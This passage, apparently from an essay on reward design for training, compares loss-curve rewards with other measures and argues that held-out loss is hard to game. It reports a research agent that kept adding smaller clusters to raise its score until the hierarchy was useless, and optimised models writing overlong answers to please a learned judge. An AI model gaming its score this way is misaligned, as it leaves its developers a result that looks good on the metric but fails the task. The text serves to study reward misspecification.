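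Side effects can also appear where nobody expects a trade-off. When Prime Intellect rewarded the word "Tuesday", the frequencies of nine other tracked words shifted by more than five percentage points. "Iron" rose by 20 points, while words such as "crystal" became rarer, apparently because the model had switched to a different style of story.

A research agent described in *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) shows the same gap with a measure other than loss. The agent had to build a hierarchy of clusters and was scored mainly on how well the items in each cluster fitted together. It found that adding more and smaller clusters always raised the score, and it kept adding them until many of the deepest clusters held a single item and the hierarchy was useless. The developers then limited the number of levels and added a measure of usability. Even so, none of 15 runs, with more than 150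 iterations in total, met all three usability criteria at once. The paper attributes this to a conflict between the criteria that better tuning would not have solved.

### The case for held-out loss

Despite these gaps, held-out loss may be a better reward than most alternatives. A student can lower it without gaming it only by giving more probability to the tokens that come next in text it has not seen. Predicting the true probability gives the lowest average loss, so overconfidence raises it. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, predicting 0.9 gives an average loss of 0.325, while predicting 0.99 gives 0.470.

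A learned judge has no such guarantee. It can give high scores to answers unlike any it saw in training, and Gao and colleagues report that optimised models sometimes wrote very long answers when people would have wanted short ones. A fixed program that averages −log p has no learned preferences to exploit. Averaging over millions of validation tokens also makes it harder to select runs that scored well by luck.

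Loss often tracks ability, too. For example, the schedules that Luo and colleagues found by minimising predicted loss also improved a model's average score on language tasks. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence for a related idea, that reward models with equal validation loss hold up equally well under optimisation, whether they reached that loss by being larger or by training on more data.

This argument supports rewarding measured loss when the policy can't change the data or code used to measure it. It gives much less support to a fitted-curve reward, because the fitted curve is itself a small learned model, often fitted to only a few points from the run it is used to score.

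### Which failures are peculiar to loss curves

Most of the failures in the earlier sections could happen with any measurable reward. Accuracy, sales figures and human ratings are all noisy, so if you pick the best-scoring of many candidates, its score overstates its quality. People and programs can make tests easier, reuse a test set until it loses its value, or change how a score is computed. All of these measures also omit some of what the designer wants.

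Loss-curve rewards are distinctive because they arrive while the student is still changing. Cutting the learning rate can lower the loss early in training but leave the final loss higher. Other rewards for gradual progress have this problem in some form, but with learning-rate controllers it arises at every step.

A reward based on a fitted curve also depends on extrapolation and an assumed curve shape. A reward model usually starts by scoring answers like those in its training data, and the answers move away from that data as optimisation continues. A forecast of the final loss lies outside the observed data from its first use. The choice between an exponential and a power law can then affect the reward more than anything measured in the run. If the program fits the curve to the policy's own losses, the policy also influences the curve used to score it, which cannot happen with a fixed reward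 model.

These failures are also easier to detect than reward misspecification in general. A designer who doubts a forecast can finish the training run, using a known amount of compute, and compare the predicted loss with the actual loss. There is no similar way to check whether a model with low loss is a good model, because that depends on what people will want from it.
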